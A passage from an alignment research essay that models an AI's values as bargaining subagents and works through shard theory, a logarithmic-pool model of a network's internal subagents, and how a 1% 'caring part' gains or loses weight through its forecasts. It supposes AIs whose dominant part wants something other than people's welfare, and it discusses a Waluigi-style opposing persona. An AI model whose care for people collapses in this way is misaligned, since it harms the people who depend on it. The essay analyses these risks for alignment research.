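Subagent models have this problem too. One summary of shard theory contrasted it with subagent models because shards may be inactive most of the time and mostly carry out learned strategies. Sotala replied that most of a person's subagents are probably inactive most of the time too, and that some of his own are little more than habits. For the theorem, whether a part has its own forecasts matters more than what the part is called.

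*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an essay from a research programme for alignment theorists, recommends judging shard theory's related claims separately. For example, reinforcement could form values as Pope and Turner describe even if Turner is wrong about private world-models.

### Why reinforcement is not bet-settling

CHAI's summary of the theory gives the example of a person who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. With enough repetition, these thoughts become a lasting influence on decisions. The process depends on what came before the reward, not on which part of the mind predicted it.

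Suppose a child chooses each afternoon between visiting a friend and playing football and that, contrary to Turner's guess, each shard makes its own forecast. The friendship shard gives the friend a 50% chance of being at home, and the football shard gives 90%. The child visits and finds the friend at home, smiling. Reinforcement strengthens the friendship shard, because thoughts about the friend led to the visit. Bet-settling would instead favor the football shard, multiplying the ratio of its weight to the friendship shard's by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

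Sotala gives an example of reinforcement working against better judgement. He noticed that looking at his phone whenever he was bored left him with fewer ideas than letting his mind wander. But the phone often showed him something interesting, and this small reward kept strengthening the habit, while the part of him that had correctly judged its long-term effect lost influence.

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms do use predictions. They strengthen an action in proportion to how far the reward exceeds the expected reward, so a perfectly predicted reward changes nothing. But under bet-settling, a party that predicts perfectly keeps gaining weight as long as its rival predicts less well.

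Reinforcement can be more like settling bets if a system is rewarded for its predictions, as some traders are in market models of the mind. Language models spend much of their training learning to predict the next word in a text. If a model had parts that made separate forecasts, this training might shift influence toward the better predictors.

### A network as a pool of subagents

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) model such parts mathematically. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next words in a text. A subagent that gives an outcome a high probability both expects and favours it. For example, someone who loved cats would give a high probability to petting one.

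The whole network combines the subagents by a weighted geometric average, also called a logarithmic pool:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}.$$

$P_i(o)$ is the probability that subagent $i$ gives to outcome $o$, and $\beta_i$ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and dividing by $Z$ makes the pooled probabilities add up to 1. Lee and colleagues chose this form partly because it suits how language models work. A typical model computes a score for each possible word by addition, then converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

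Lee and colleagues define a subagent's utility from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability the subagent assigns to it. A subagent gains from joining the pool if its expected utility is higher when outcomes are drawn from the pool's distribution than from its own. They ask whether every member can gain at once.

Two agents can't both gain from pooling their probabilities when there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose Alice and Bob will have either pizza or salad, and Alice gives pizza a higher probability than Bob does. The pool's probability for pizza falls between theirs. Alice can gain from this lower figure only if she gives pizza less than 50%, and Bob can gain from the higher figure only if he gives it more than 50%. Both conditions can't hold, because Bob's probability for pizza would then be higher than Alice's.

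With three outcomes, both people can gain from pooling. Suppose Alice gives pizza 90%, sushi 8% and salad 2%, while Bob gives them 90%, 2% and 8%. With equal weights, the pool gives pizza about 91.8% and each of the others about 4.1%. Each person's expected utility rises from about −0.375 to −0.360 because the pool puts more probability on pizza, which they both favour.

Lee and colleagues prove that some sets of subagents can't all gain under any choice of positive weights, and that a subagent may gain while one of its own smaller parts loses. If the network took an ordinary average of the distributions instead, no subagent could gain without another losing. An ordinary average amounts to picking one subagent at random to decide, which can be very bad for a subagent whose goals differ from the others'.

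Lee and colleagues allow the weights to change when developers give a network further training or a new prompt. They work out what follows from a change in the weights, but they do not make the weights depend on predictive success. To a first approximation, a small change $\Delta\beta_i$ in each weight changes the log probability of an outcome by

$$\sum_i \Delta\beta_i\Big(\log P_i(o) - \mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i]\Big).$$

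The term in brackets is the log probability that subagent $i$ gave to the outcome, minus the average log probability it would give to outcomes drawn from the pool. Training that adjusted the weights to make the observed outcomes more likely would increase the weight of subagents for which this term was high.

This would only partly resemble bet-settling. Suppose a coin lands heads 68% of the time, and two subagents always give heads probabilities of 70% and 60%. Training would settle on weights of about 79% and 21% respectively, because the pool would then give heads exactly 68%. The less accurate subagent would keep about a fifth of the weight because it corrects for the other's overestimate. Under bet-settling, its weight would tend to zero, because 60% is further from 68% than 70% is.

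Lee and colleagues' model also can't represent someone who expects rain but wants sunshine, because a subagent's expectations and wishes are the same distribution. If its weights followed accuracy, influence would go to the subagents that favoured whatever was going to happen anyway. In Critch and Russell's model, by contrast, parties can have any combination of beliefs and goals.

Suppose a developer deliberately increases the weight of a helpful persona, which Lee and colleagues call Luigi, while holding the network's overall behaviour nearly constant. To cancel out most of Luigi's added influence, either other components that push in the same direction must lose weight or an opposing component, called Waluigi, must gain some. A developer who tried to strengthen a concern for people in this way could therefore strengthen something opposed to it. Lee and colleagues also find that, when the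 total change is limited to a small amount, bringing out the opposing component and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the helpful one alone.

These results don't show that a trained network contains such subagents. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into any number of subagents, and that one can choose some of them freely and construct others to make up the difference. So one could describe any language model as containing a human-caring subagent with 1% of the weight, by including others that cancel it out. The 1% matters only if it is a fact about how the AI makes its decisions, not just one way of describing its outputs.

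Ngo hopes that a better theory will eventually help researchers find subagents by searching a network's internal activity, but that theory is at an early stage. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a post written under his mentorship, proposes two properties that a theory of internally inconsistent agents might have and suggests fields that might help formalize them. It builds on the idea that inconsistent preferences may protect an agent from internal reward hacking. If so, a capable agent might stay inconsistent, and a fixed set of starting weights might not describe it well.

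### A concern for people that starts at 1%

Now suppose that an AI does have a weak concern for people, and for the right thing. Its "caring part" has 1% of the bargaining weight, and its "main part", which wants something else, has 99%. Suppose also that from some moment on the AI's policy is ex ante Pareto-optimal for the two parts. The theorem requires this last assumption, but nobody has shown that training produces an AI like this.

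The AI deals with people who keep 70% of their promises, and it observes one promise at a time. The table shows the caring part's typical weight after 200 promises, ignoring random variation.

| Caring part's forecast that a promise will be kept | Main part's forecast | Caring part's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, from a shared world-model | 70%, from the same model | 1% |
| 70% | 60% | About 43% |
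| 80% | 70% | About 0.004% |
| 60%, copied from the main part | 60% | 1% |

In the first case, the AI uses one set of predictions for all its goals, as Turner expects of shards. The caring part's weight stays at 1% however much the AI learns. This holds even when the predictions are wrong, because both parts make the same mistakes and so neither loses weight to the other. If the parts began with separate beliefs, Hanson's argument about shared origins suggests that they might still come to agree once they knew how training had formed them.

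People's share can change even if the weight stays the same, as Bob's did when the cake turned out to be full of nuts. For example, if the AI finds a very profitable use for the land people live on, it may give them less. Further training could also change the weight directly.

### Better forecasts about people

In the second case, the caring part predicts people better than the main part does. This could happen if the AI's concern for people were active mainly in conversations, and the AI stored much of what it learned there in memories it rarely used for other goals.

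The forecasts are the same as in the coin example, so the caring part's log odds rise by 0.0216 per promise, and the two parts have equal weight after about 213 promises. Only observations about people contribute to this rise. If one observation in a thousand is of a promise and the two parts agree about everything else, they reach equal weight after about 213,000 observations.

The caring part must also predict other subjects about as well as the main part does. Suppose its forecasts are worse by 0.0001 in log probability on each of the other 999 observations. It then loses 0.0999 on those observations for every 0.0216 it gains from a promise, so its weight falls even though it predicts people better.

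The caring part's advantage may not last, either. The main part also needs good forecasts about people, since an AI that trades with people needs to know whether they will keep their promises. If, after 50 promises, the planner starts using the caring part's forecasts for every goal, the caring part's weight odds will have risen only about threefold, to 3 to 99, and will stay there. If the main part instead learns by Bayes' rule and initially gives the correct forecast a 10% chance, the caring part's odds can typically rise no more than tenfold, to 10 to 99.

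Evidence can make a small concern for people large only if, over a long period, the agent's main part makes worse predictions about people than the caring part does. This seems unlikely in a capable AI that often deals with people, unless something prevents it from using what it knows about people for its other goals.

### Wishful beliefs about people

The caring part might instead overestimate how reliable people are. In the table's third case, it expects them to keep 80% of their promises, while the main part correctly expects 70%. The caring part's log odds fall by about 0.028 per promise, so its odds reach 1 to 1,000,000 after about 327 promises. If people need so little that the AI looks after them until the odds fall below 1 to 1,000, they might notice no change for about 82 promises and then lose all of the AI's care.

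This can happen only if the AI's concern for people comes with a mistaken belief about them that evidence doesn't correct. In Lee and colleagues' model, a subagent that wants people to keep their promises also expects them to. An AI whose parts worked this way could lose its concern for people just because they often behaved worse than it expected. But caring about someone doesn't require thinking well of them. A parent can love a child and still expect the child to lie about homework.

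If the caring part can learn, it loses much less bargaining weight. Suppose it initially gives the correct forecast a one-in-ten chance, while the main part is already sure of it. The caring part's odds then settle at about 1 to 990, a tenth of their starting value.

A caring part that worries about people might predict disasters that don't happen. It would lose as much bargaining weight for being too pessimistic as for being too optimistic.

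### Copying the common forecast

An investor with no special knowledge of any company can match the market, before fees, by buying an index fund, which holds shares in proportion to the companies' market values. A trader betting on coin flips is in the same position if she uses the market price as her forecast. If heads costs 60 cents, she puts 60% of her money on heads and 40% on tails, and gets all her money back either way.

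The caring part can keep its weight in the same way. In the fourth case, it copies the main part's 60% forecast, which is wrong, and still has 1% of the weight after 200 promises.

Copying also works when the other parts disagree. Suppose the caring part has 1% of the weight and two other parts have 49.5% each. One forecasts an 80% chance that the person will keep a promise, and the other forecasts 60%. The caring part adopts their weighted average, 70%. If the person keeps the promise, the other parts' weights change to about 57% and 42%, and the caring part still has 1%. If the other parts make the same forecasts for the next promise, the caring part has to copy the new weighted average, about 71.4%.

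The caring part can combine this with any special knowledge it has about people. Suppose it starts out giving a 50% chance that its own forecasts are right throughout, and a 50% chance that the main part's are. It then gives any series of observations at least half the probability that the main part does, so its weight odds can never fall below 1 to 198, half their starting value. If its own forecasts alone would have raised its odds 99-fold, the mixed belief raises them fiftyfold, to 50 to 99. It gives up half of its possible gain but avoids the collapse that a stubborn belief can cause.

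For this to work, the caring part must have access to the other parts' forecasts and doubt its own judgement where it has no special knowledge. At least one other part must make its own forecasts, because if every part copies the others, there is no common forecast to copy. When the AI acts for a part, it relies on that part's beliefs. So if the caring part copies a false forecast about people, it keeps its weight, but the AI uses that forecast when it tries to help them.

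### Evidence from before the bargain

An AI has probably learned from an enormous amount of text about people before its parts could agree on a policy. Even if its caring part predicted that text better than the other parts did, it gains no weight for this under the theorem.

This is because each party judges a policy by its beliefs at the time of choosing. Suppose Alice and Bob have both seen that the cake is red, and Alice then proposes that she gets the cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Bob now expects nothing from this bet, so he has no reason to accept it, even if he was 90% sure of green that morning. Giving Alice the whole cake would still be Pareto-optimal, but so would halving it or giving it all to Bob. The theorem gives no reason to prefer any of these, even though Alice's prediction was correct.

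An earlier record of good predictions could still affect the starting weights. Training might have strengthened the caring part because it predicted well, or the main part might give up some weight in return for what the caring part knows. Either would help explain why the caring part starts at 1%. Multiplying the 1% by the old likelihoods would then count the same evidence twice.

It is unclear when, if ever, the parts of a trained network strike the bargain. It might happen when the AI notices that its values conflict and commits to a policy for reconciling them, or when it designs a successor to serve all of its values. The later it happens, the more the parts will have learned from the same data and the less they will still disagree. If their forecasts were as close as 70% and 69%, a caring part that started with 1% of the weight would need about 19,500 more promises to reach equal weight,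 and a new bargain that ignored past predictions would restart the count.
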